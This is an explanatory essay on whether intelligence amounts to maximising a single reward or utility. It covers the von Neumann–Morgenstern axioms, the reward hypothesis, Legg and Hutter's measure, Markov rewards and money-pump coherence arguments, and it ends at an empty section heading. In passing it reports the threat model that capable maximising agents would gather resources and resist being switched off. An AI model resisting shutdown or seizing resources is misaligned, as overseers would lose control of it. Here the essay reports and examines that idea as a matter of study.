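# Is intelligence the maximisation of a single objective, and must an agent be a single thing?

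## What does it mean to define intelligence as maximising one objective?

Decision theory, economics and much of artificial intelligence share what we will call the single-objective view of intelligence. On this view, an agent is a system whose behaviour people can usefully predict by treating it as pursuing goals based on the information it has. The agent is intelligent to the extent that it is good at maximising one quantity, which economists usually call utility and AI researchers usually call reward.

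Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six leading definitions. One is maximising reward, and others appeal to IQ tests, adaptation or the speed of learning. Chen prefers a definition based on the ability to predict. But the single-objective view has the most mathematics behind it.

### Utility, reward and policy

Suppose a woman decides each morning whether to cycle to work or catch the bus. She loves cycling in the dry, puts up with the bus, and hates cycling in the rain. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Hers gives a dry ride 10, the bus 6 and a wet ride 0. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With a 30% chance of rain, cycling has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The bus is worth 6 whatever the weather, so she cycles.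 At a 40% chance of rain the two options tie, and above that the bus has the higher expected utility.

Now let the mornings run on for a year. Reward is a number an agent receives at each step, and the agent's task is to make the total over time as large as possible. If every commute pays her 10, 6 or 0, the year's total measures how well she has chosen. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation the agent can meet. "Cycle if the chance of rain is below 40%, otherwise take the bus" is a policy, and on these numbers no other does better. (This assumes that today's choice leaves tomorrow's commute alone. If a soaking gave her a week's cold, she would have to look further ahead than the next ride.)

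### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

It is fair to ask where the 10, the 6 and the 0 come from. Most people have preferences about getting wet; few have a number for it. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that preferences alone are enough to produce the numbers, as long as the preferences meet four conditions. These are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate for AI researchers. They apply to gambles, meaning options with uncertain outcomes:

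1. Completeness. Given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Indifference between an apple and a banana counts as a judgement; having no view about how they compare does not.
2. Transitivity. If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Its preferences never run in a circle.
3. Independence. Mixing the same third option into two gambles, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. This has to hold whatever the bias of the coins.
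4. Continuity. If B falls between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. We can use continuity to build this function. Suppose a dry ride has utility 10 and a wet ride 0. If the cyclist is indifferent between taking the bus and cycling with a 60% chance of a dry ride, the bus has utility 6. The scale is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by the same positive number changes none of her choices.

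This is a strong result, but it is easy to read too much into it. The agent can want anything, so someone who loves getting soaked can satisfy the axioms. The agent doesn't have to calculate either. If the cyclist decides by feel and her choices fit the axioms, an observer can still write down a utility function for her. Nor does the agent need skill, since someone with perfectly consistent preferences may be hopeless at reading a forecast. For agents that meet the axioms, the theorem therefore supplies the "one quantity" in the single-objective view, but it doesn't show that they are "good at maximising" it. Whether a rational agent has to meet the axioms is a separate dispute.

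### From goals to reward

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes physical advantages such as strong legs or a fast bicycle. The definition does not commit him to a single objective or to maximisation, since it refers to goals in the plural and does not mention maximising anything. He also denied that intelligence is a single thing, writing that it involves many mechanisms, only some of which researchers had managed to put into computers.

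To get from McCarthy's definition to the single-objective view, we need a further claim about goals. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward by trial and error, supplied it in 2004. His reward hypothesis is that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) remark in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that researchers often take it for granted that reward is general enough to capture all goals and purposes. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the hypothesis among the field's dogmas.

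Put McCarthy and Sutton together and the result is a research programme. If intelligence is the computational part of achieving goals, and every goal is a reward to maximise, then, as Bowling and colleagues point out, anyone who solves reinforcement learning has done enough to build AI. (They also worked out which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to be true of it; the four axioms alone do not guarantee a reward that the agent can compute from its latest experience.)

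The reward hypothesis is about what a goal is, but in *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) later proposed a bolder hypothesis about where abilities come from. They proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. An agent perceives, remembers and plans because doing so gets it more reward from its surroundings. Their example is a squirrel whose only objective is to be less hungry. In a real wood, the squirrel needs perception to pick out good nuts, motor control to gather them, planning to decide where to hide them, memory to find them again, and some social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where they are. None of these abilities has to be set as a separate goal. Silver and his colleagues argue that a squirrel that minimised pain or maximised its lifespan would need much the same abilities, so the exact choice of reward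 may not matter much.

Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every move before the end. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. With only one objective, AlphaZero discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead. But Go is a favourable case for the hypothesis, because its rules already supply a single objective. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Scalar reward is not enough* and argue that a squirrel in a wood has several objectives.

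### Legg and Hutter's measure

None of this provides a way to compare two agents. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out to write a formula for doing so. They began by collecting psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looking for common features. They found an individual dealing with surroundings it does not fully know, and succeeding by the standard of some goal. Legg and Hutter summarised this by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

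To make this formal, they needed a way to give an agent a goal without assuming that it understands language, so they used rewards, as animal trainers do. In their illustration, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent and the guess is its action. The environment is whatever tosses the coins and pays out. It sends back an observation (how the coins fell) and a reward (a dollar or nothing). With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. With biased coins, it may be better to guess none or two, and an intelligent player will notice this after a while and switch.

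An agent's score is then a sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, and μ ranges over every environment that a computer program can describe. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where the total reward is at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

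There are infinitely many environments and they cannot all count equally, so they have to be weighted. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. When environments are weighted by simplicity, an agent that expects simple patterns will do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor outright.

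Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 1 bit and 3 bits, so the formula gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A expects a reward of 0.6 in the simple environment and a perfect 1.0 in the complex one. Agent B expects 0.9 and 0.1, respectively.

| | Simple environment (weight 1/2) | Complex environment (weight 1/8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 | 1.0 × 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.425 |
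| Agent B | 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.0125 | 0.4625 |

B counts as more intelligent than A, although B is nearly useless in the complex environment and A's plain average is much higher (0.8 against 0.5). The same calculation gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations and mostly repeats the best ones.

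AIXI, Hutter's theoretical ideal agent, gets the highest possible score. It weights every computable environment by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, then picks the action with the greatest expected future reward across all of them. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment, and even if K were known, the remaining calculation would be too large to carry out.

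### Three claims that go by one name

Someone who says that intelligence is maximisation might mean any of three things. The first is the definitional claim that the word "intelligence" means maximisation, or ought to. Legg and Hutter make a claim of this kind when they propose their formula as a definition of machine intelligence.

The descriptive claim is that observers can describe intelligent behaviour as maximisation, whatever process produces it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves this for any agent whose preferences satisfy its axioms. Sutton's account of goals is similar. Matuschak's reading notes, *Rich Sutton*, summarise it as the view that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps an observer understand its behaviour, with a thermostat as the puzzle case.

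The predictive claim is that agents tend to become maximisers as they get more capable. This claim is behind a familiar worry about advanced AI, that a superintelligence with almost any goal would use every resource within reach to pursue it. The forum essay *What is intelligence* traces the worry to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and replies that humans are intelligent and have no fixed goals.

These come apart. Start with the descriptive claim, which can be true while the definitional one is false. Silver and colleagues grant that one can encode any behaviour at all as the maximisation of some reward, provided one chooses the reward to suit. Pay a stone 1 for every second it lies still, and the stone is a perfect maximiser. So the bare fact that a maximising description fits cannot be what makes something intelligent. (Silver and colleagues know this, which is why they claim something stronger,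 that the abilities will arise from simple rewards that nobody picked to produce them.)

The definitional claim can likewise hold without the descriptive one, if intelligence is an ability that an agent may leave unused. A chess master who throws a game to please her daughter is no less intelligent for it, even if she spends the rest of her day on five aims that no single number captures. Legg and Hutter considered an agent with no objective, and set the case aside because its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Their formula therefore measures the reward an agent actually collects, so a brilliant agent that ignored the reward would score poorly.

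A definition of intelligence also doesn't settle what engineers or evolution will produce. Legg and Hutter's definition ignores an agent's internal structure, so a system could in principle score highly by having an enormous stock of good habits, with no drive to increase anything once the test was over. Such a system would be consistent with the definitional claim but would be evidence against the predictive one. Conversely, if Chen is right that intelligence consists of predicting well and benefiting from the predictions, competition or the way companies train AI systems might still push good predictors towards pursuing a single quantity. The predictive claim would then be true even though the definitional claim was false.

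In "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues argue that a maximiser in a rich environment will acquire abilities. This is easily confused with the predictive claim, which is the converse, that a system with abilities will become a maximiser. AlphaZero is some evidence for Silver and colleagues' claim but none for the predictive claim, since its designers made it a maximiser from the start.

The three claims also depend on different kinds of evidence. Chen, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, holds that a proposed definition of a vague everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory, but that it makes little sense to call it right or wrong. The descriptive claim depends on theorems and on how well the descriptions fit real behaviour without ad hoc exceptions. The predictive claim is an empirical claim about agents and could turn out to be false.

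### Why people like the view, and what it takes for granted

Defining intelligence as maximising one objective is appealing partly because the definition can be exact. A psychologist's old definition, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", leaves "abstract" undefined, and a formula leaves less room for that kind of vagueness. Even with an exact formula, though, nobody can compute an agent's true score. Legg and Hutter answer that mathematicians have the same trouble with randomness. They can define a random sequence precisely, as one with no regularities, but no finite set of tests can rule out every regularity. On this view, researchers should look for better tests and keep the definition.

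The other attraction of this definition is that it applies to many kinds of agent and goal. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people, so it can't be used to compare a person with a dog, a fly or a chatbot. Legg and Hutter's score is a single absolute number for anything that can receive signals and act. Because the formalism doesn't specify what causes the reward, it covers goals as different as winning at Go, cleaning a kitchen and filling a stomach. Silver and colleagues add that a single objective explains why an ability exists at all. For example, an animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs because animals that can't tell them apart get eaten.

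These definitions implicitly assume that there is one agent and one environment, separated by a sharp boundary that only actions, observations and rewards cross. Silver and colleagues count only the decision-maker as the agent, so a squirrel's brain is the agent, while its paws, its stomach and all the other squirrels belong to the environment. The reward also comes from the environment. Legg and Hutter define the agent as a function that takes in the history so far and outputs the next action. They don't restrict what implements the function, so a committee or a whole company could be the agent, but the mathematics would treat it as one thing with one stream of reward, even if its members wanted different things and were trying to predict each other.

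## Can every goal be written as a single reward?

Sutton's reward hypothesis covers "all" of what people mean by goals and purposes, so one goal that no reward can capture would refute it. Whether such a goal exists depends on what counts as a goal and on what information the reward may use. Bowling and colleagues defined both and then proved which goals a reward can capture.

### Goals as preferences over histories

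In their set-up, a history is a complete record of what an agent has observed and done so far. A goal is a preference between histories or, because the world may be unpredictable, between gambles over them. A goal is defined without reference to the agent's surroundings, which determine only which histories the agent can bring about. For example, a climber in a Dutch village can prefer histories in which she stands on top of Everest to those in which she doesn't.

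Policies are ranked by the histories they lead to. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the agent always likes the first policy's gamble over histories at least as much as the second's. A policy can be worse for the first thousand steps and still count as better overall, so the definition works for goals with no deadline. In these terms, the reward hypothesis is that for any such goal, there is a reward whose expected total ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. The total may include a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, that shrinks the value of whatever comes after a step.

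If the agent's preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a reward of this kind always exists. Under these axioms, every history has a utility. The reward at each step is the amount by which that step changed the utility of the history so far. If the history was worth 3 and the next step makes it worth 5, the reward is 2. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so an agent that maximises their sum is pursuing its goal.

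However, the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For example, a man might want exactly one coffee a day, in the morning or the afternoon, with tea the other time. A day with one coffee is worth 1 to him, and a day with two or none is worth 0. His preferences satisfy all four axioms. But an afternoon coffee earns him +1 if he had tea in the morning and −1 if he had coffee, so whoever assigns the reward has to remember what he drank in the morning. A goal about a whole life could require remembering that whole life, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

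### The fifth axiom

Reinforcement learning researchers mostly use Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest step. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to guarantee that such a reward exists.

The axiom is easiest to understand when γ = 1, which means there is no discounting. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two histories the agent gets, and one extra step must be added to the start of one of them. Under the axiom, the agent doesn't care which history gets the extra step. For example, suppose the coin decides whether someone spends the weekend in Rome or painting a fence, and she must queue for an hour before one of the two. Either way, she has a 50% chance of queueing. If her γ is 1, she doesn't care which weekend the queue comes before, however much she prefers Rome. If she would rather queue before painting the fence, because she hates to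 put off the better weekend, then she discounts, and her γ is below 1.

For other values of γ the coin has to be biased. Write t for the extra step and A and B for the two histories. The agent must be indifferent between these two gambles:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1+γ), and B with probability γ/(1+γ)
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1+γ), and A with probability γ/(1+γ)

From here the reward takes only a few lines of algebra. The four axioms let us replace each gamble with its expected utility. Setting the two equal and multiplying through by 1+γ gives

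u(t then A) + γ·u(B) = u(t then B) + γ·u(A)

Now let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens at all, and give it a utility of 0. The equation becomes

u(t then A) = u(t) + γ·u(A)

If we call u(t) the reward for step t, then the utility of any history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this rule repeatedly to the rest turns the whole utility into a discounted sum of rewards. Conversely, preferences that come from such a sum satisfy all five axioms. So a reward that depends only on the latest step exists exactly when all five axioms hold, a result called the Markov reward theorem. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof.

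The coffee drinker violates the fifth axiom because he prefers coffee in the afternoon after a morning tea, but tea after a morning coffee. Under the axiom, an earlier step can weaken or erase a preference about what follows but can't reverse it, because γ can't be negative. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had already proposed a similar axiom called memorylessness, under which an agent can ignore the past when it compares possible futures. Bowling and colleagues showed that the two axioms have the same effect if γ may also be greater than 1.

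An easy fix for the coffee drinker is to write down what he had in the morning and count the note as part of his present situation. The latest step then contains everything the reward depends on. Violations of the fifth axiom often come from a missing record like this, and a designer can repair them by giving the agent, or whoever rewards it, a better memory. Violations of the first four are more serious, because no reward can then express the goal, however much information it takes into account.

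### The triviality problem

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain why a reward should rank every policy rather than only put the right one on top. For any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation, there is a reward that gives the agent 1 when it does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The policy then earns the largest possible reward at every step. The stone in the previous section was a perfect maximiser for the same reason.

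The descriptive claim, that observers can describe intelligent behaviour as maximisation, is therefore empty unless we restrict which rewards are allowed. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes a similar complaint about economics. The typical innovator can expect to earn almost nothing from innovating, so a theorist who wants to describe innovators as maximisers has to add "calling" and "personal fulfillment" to their reward. Once the reward includes the innovator's whole situation, Glukhov argues, it seems impossible to identify what the innovator is maximising.

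Skalse and Abate's solution is to require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. In a hard problem like robotics, nobody finds the best policy, so a reward is useful only if it correctly compares the mediocre policies that training produces. Abel and colleagues (2021) make the same point with a small grid containing a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

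Under this stricter test, the hypothesis is no longer trivial, and it fails for some tasks. Abel and colleagues considered tasks in which a designer divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, or ranks them in more detail, and proved that for some of these tasks no Markov reward gives the right order. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the agent's situation is just its position. The agent may always go north, or always east, south or west. Whether a move is acceptable on one square therefore depends on the moves the agent makes on the other squares, and a reward that depends only on one square and one move can't take account of that.

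A smaller example of theirs has the same structure as the coffee drinker's day, and here we can check the impossibility by hand. Suppose each drink at each time of day has its own reward. The two acceptable days earn

(morning coffee + afternoon tea) and (morning tea + afternoon coffee)

and the two unacceptable days earn

(morning coffee + afternoon coffee) and (morning tea + afternoon tea).

Both pairs contain the same four rewards, so they have the same sum. The acceptable days can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers we choose. (Either acceptable day on its own is no trouble. Pay him for morning coffee and afternoon tea, and that day wins. The difficulty comes from wanting both.)

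Abel and colleagues tested how often such cases arise by generating random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, 200 sets at a time. Most of the environments had four situations and three actions. In nearly every condition, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists and reports when there is none.

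Bowling and colleagues reject another of the 2021 counterexamples, in which the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one solely in a situation the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical histories, so on Bowling's definition of a goal they are equally good. This seems right for most tasks, but people sometimes care about what could have happened as well as what did. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A designer who knows the environment can list every situation from which the agent could return and write a reward accordingly. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward captures the instruction in all environments, and designers usually want a learning agent because they don't know the environment in advance.

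### Values that resist comparison

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues argue that anyone who writes a goal as a Markov reward accepts the five axioms of the Markov reward theorem, and should check whether the goal fits them. The reward hypothesis is their third dogma. The first is that researchers model environments in detail but have no standard model of an agent, and the second is that they treat learning as a search for a solution, after which learning stops. Abel and colleagues want the field to drop the first two entirely. They are less critical of the third, which they admit is hardly a dogma, since Sutton offered it as a hypothesis.

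Abel and colleagues start with completeness, the axiom that the agent can compare any two options. The philosopher Ruth Chang has written about values that seem to resist comparison, such as happiness and justice. Abel and colleagues add an everyday example, a walk on the beach and eating breakfast, and ask what common scale could measure the value of both.

Someone who can't rank two options doesn't necessarily find them equally good. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one of the options. If I am indifferent between an apple and a banana, adding a penny to the apple should make me prefer it. But someone torn between a career in medicine and a career in music can stay torn even if the doctor's salary rises by a thousand pounds, which means she didn't find the two careers equally good. Giving each career a single score can't reproduce this pattern, because either one score is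 already higher or the two are equal, and if they are equal, the smallest raise breaks the tie.

She will eventually choose a career, but she has no ranking to consult. An observer who took her choice as proof that she preferred that career would be choosing a description that hides this. The problem is smaller when the goal is specific. As Chang says, a stick isn't greater than a billiard ball, though it may be greater in length or in mass. A specific purpose often settles which respect to compare things in. Someone designing a kitchen robot, for example, can compare any two outcomes by how clean the kitchen is. Completeness is much harder to believe for an agent that is supposed to serve everything its owner cares about. As early as 1962, the mathematician Robert Aumann thought it was too strong an assumption to make about people, and he built a version of utility theory without it.

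### The Allais choices

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that many people make in a way that violates independence, the axiom about mixing the same third option into two gambles. In the usual dollar version, someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| | 89 of the tickets | 10 of the tickets | The last ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
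| Gamble B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Gamble C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, the certain million, over B. Many of the same people choose D over C, since the chances of winning are about the same and D's prize is five times larger. But A and B pay the same as each other on the first 89 tickets, and so do C and D, so under independence, those tickets should not affect either choice. On the remaining 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Someone who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D, and no assignment of utilities to the three prizes can produce both popular choices.

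One defence is that the people who give these answers are making a mistake. Bowling and colleagues take a line like this on human irrationality in general: a goal is one thing and the behaviour of someone pursuing it is another, so the findings of psychologists about behaviour don't show that the goals themselves are irrational. Another defence is to redescribe the prizes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is more painful than getting nothing in a gamble that would probably have paid nothing anyway, so the two "nothings" deserve different utilities. That is a reasonable thing to say about regret. But if we may split outcomes as finely as we like, we can make any choices at all consistent, and we are back with the triviality problem. (Whether a person who sticks to the Allais choices loses anything by it is a matter for the next section.)

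Ordinary caution about risk differs from the Allais choices because the four axioms allow it. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes it. A cautious agent might instead maximise the average square root of its total, which is about 2.2 for the reliable policy and 1.7 for the gamble, so it turns the gamble down. It is still maximising an expected utility. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless discounting is very steep, no second Markov reward always adds up to the square root of the first one's total, or to the result of any other standard formula for caution. Whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent already has, and the latest step doesn't contain that information. Here too, the agent can get round the problem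 by keeping a running total.

### Two objectives and one number

Silver and colleagues anticipated the objection that agents have several objectives. They wrote in "Reward is enough" that a single number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Vamplew and colleagues reply that an agent that maximises a weighted sum of objectives cannot reach some good compromises between them.

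They are right, and a small example proves it. Suppose a designer gives each of three policies for a driverless taxi a punctuality score and a safety score. The first policy scores (10, 0) and is punctual but dangerous. The second scores (0, 10) and is safe but hours late. The third scores (4, 4) and is tolerable on both.

| Policy | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 | The smaller of the two scores |
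|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the weights are positive and add up to 1, one of them is at least a half, so one of the extreme policies scores at least 5, while the compromise always scores 4. No choice of weights selects the compromise, even though it may be the only one of the three taxis that people would be willing to ride in. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if no weighted sum of several objectives reproduces a ranking of policies by their expected scores on those objectives, then no other Markov reward does either.

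The smaller of the two scores, shown in the last column, is also a single number, and maximising it selects the compromise. So the example refutes the idea that every trade-off can be expressed as a set of fixed weights, but not the idea that an agent with two objectives maximises one quantity.

That quantity can be a reward if the designer takes the smaller of the two scores for each journey and then averages the results. This average is an ordinary expected utility and satisfies the four axioms. The agent must keep both running totals for the reward to work. If the totals so far are 3 and 5, the next point on the first objective raises the smaller total and earns a reward of 1, while a point on the second earns nothing.

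Skalse and Abate average each objective first and then take the smaller average. If a fair coin chooses between the two extreme policies, each objective averages 5, so the coin toss ranks above the compromise, even though each extreme policy alone ranks below it. That violates independence, so no reward can produce this ranking, with or without a memory. The policies can still be ranked by a single number, but that number isn't the expected total of any reward. The reward hypothesis therefore fails in this case, while the looser claim that the agent maximises one quantity survives.

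Vamplew and colleagues also mention lexicographic preferences, in which one objective has absolute priority and the others only break ties. A taxi that put safety first in this way would reject even a tiny extra risk, however much time it saved. Such preferences violate continuity, and Vamplew and colleagues are correct that no single number can represent them in general. But I doubt that many people have such a goal, because every trip carries some risk and a taxi that gave safety absolute priority would never drive anywhere.

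One response to these difficulties is to keep several rewards separate. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that multidimensional rewards can pick out every set of fixed policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the coffee drinker, one reward could count coffees and another could count teas. Requiring at least one of each would then pick out exactly the two acceptable days. Bowling and colleagues observe that any goal that needs more than one reward must break at least one of the five axioms.

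Silver and colleagues prefer a single reward because they think a solution to the general problem will also solve the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues argue that a single reward is itself a special case of several rewards, so theirs is the general problem. They add that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adjust almost at once when its priorities change, whereas an agent that has only ever received the combined reward has no basis for adapting. This is a good reason to build agents with several rewards, but it has little bearing on whether one reward could have expressed the agent's goal at any given moment.

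### The evolutionary reply

Vamplew and colleagues argue from biology too. Animals get hungry, thirsty and frightened, and the value of food relative to water changes with the state of the body, so they see no single reward that an animal could be maximising. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, share this conclusion but concede that the argument doesn't work. A fixed formula can combine many drives into one number, and if the weights change with hunger, hunger can be part of what the reward depends on. They look for problems in the axioms instead.

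Hamidi and Deacon argue against completeness on the grounds that evolution produces organisms that nobody can rank. Grass and grasshoppers live in different ways, and there is no fact about which is better. That may be so, but the completeness axiom is about one agent's preferences. A grasshopper could rank every history open to it even if nobody could say whether it is better than grass. The argument would work only if evolution itself were the agent, and Hamidi and Deacon deny that it is one.

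Their case against independence is better. They suggest that an animal treats many of its needs as conditions to satisfy, not quantities to increase, because bodies have lethal limits. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the animal will accept at most a 5% chance of death.

- Foraging near the burrow brings 4 units of food with a 4% risk.
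- Foraging in the open brings 10 units with an 8% risk.
- Staying in the burrow brings no food and has no risk.

Foraging in the open exceeds the risk budget, so the animal prefers to stay near the burrow. Mixing each option half and half with staying in gives an average of 2 units of food with a 2% risk near the burrow, and 5 units with a 4% risk in the open. The open option is now within the budget and brings more food, so the animal prefers it. Mixing both options with the same third option has reversed the preference, which independence forbids. Bowling and colleagues had constructed a more abstract case of the same kind.

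This animal's best plan is to go into the open with a probability of 5/8 and otherwise stay at home, which uses up the budget exactly. No reward can make that plan better than all the others. Whenever a random mixture of options earns the highest expected reward, each option in it earns just as much, so going into the open every time would earn the same expected reward as the mixture.

The argument assumes that the animal limits its total risk rather than trading risk against food at a fixed rate. If each percentage point of risk cancelled out a certain amount of food, the animal would satisfy independence and a reward would describe it well. Biologists would have to determine which is true of real animals, and the answer may differ from one need to another.

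Abel and Ho, who co-wrote "Three Dogmas", have since moved away from asking whether reward is adequate. Their paper *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats reward as one of many languages for writing down goals. A reward of 7 has no meaning alone, just as a word has none outside a language. Its meaning is the ranking of policies it helps to produce, and two quite different rewards can mean the same thing. A small change to a reward can also alter its meaning by accident. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward herself for every day on which she beats the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises herself for getting slower, her best plan is to keep slowing down and speeding up again forever.

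Abel and Ho list other languages, including rewards with constraints, lexicographic orderings, temporal logic formulas (which can state conditions such as "visit A before B") and satisficing, where the agent looks for something good enough. These can all express goals that a Markov reward can't. Markov rewards remain popular largely because they are easy to compute with. An agent can work out the value of a long plan by adding the reward for its first step to the value of the remaining steps. The purpose of the fifth axiom was to guarantee this equation.

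## Must a rational agent act as if it had one utility function?

An agent that meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has a utility function, but an agent need not meet them. Many writers on AI still expect capable agents to meet them, because an agent that breaks the axioms is liable to throw away things it wants. This is the coherence argument, and it provides much of the support for the predictive claim that capable agents tend to become maximisers.

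A dominated strategy is a course of action that leaves an agent worse off, by its own preferences, than another it could have taken. The argument then runs:

1. Any agent that observers can't describe as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So observers will be able to describe sufficiently capable AI systems as maximising expected utility.

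In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument that a rational agent must act as if it had one utility function. People who accept this conclusion usually expect such agents to gather resources and resist being switched off.

### Sixty dollars to the dean

The usual support for the first premise is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent willingly accepts but that leaves it poorer with nothing in return. *Money-Pump Arguments*, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), begins with a job offer in 1955. A university can employ a candidate as a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. She prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the added prestige is worth more to her than $500. But she prefers assistant to full, because $1,000 is a lot of money. Her preferences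 form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

She starts with the full professorship, and the dean, who knows her preferences, offers her three swaps at $20 each.

| She gives up | She gets | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|
| Full professorship | Assistant professorship | $20 |
| Assistant professorship | Associate professorship | $40 |
| Associate professorship | Full professorship | $60 |

She now has the job she started with and $60 less, and the dean can make the same offers again. If she had refused every offer, she would have the same job and still have the $60, so her strategy was dominated.

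Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the best-known statement of the case in AI safety. His version of the pump uses pizza toppings and costs the agent a penny, but he also applies the idea to agents whose preferences aren't obviously circular. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges is consistent with all her trades.

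Yudkowsky makes the same point about a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives and would never put a price on one. If he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one person and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could save more people by moving the money. If no such change would save more lives, then (leaving aside projects too big for his remaining budget) an observer can describe him as paying a consistent price per life, even if he never thinks of one.

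A similar argument applies to probabilities. Suppose someone gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on heads and 70 cents for one that returns a dollar on tails. The pair costs her $1.30 and always returns exactly $1, an arrangement known as a Dutch book. Yudkowsky places these results in a large family of "coherence theorems", which he takes to show that an agent that isn't defeating its own purposes must look, from outside, as if it had consistent utilities and probabilities.

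### What if she sees it coming?

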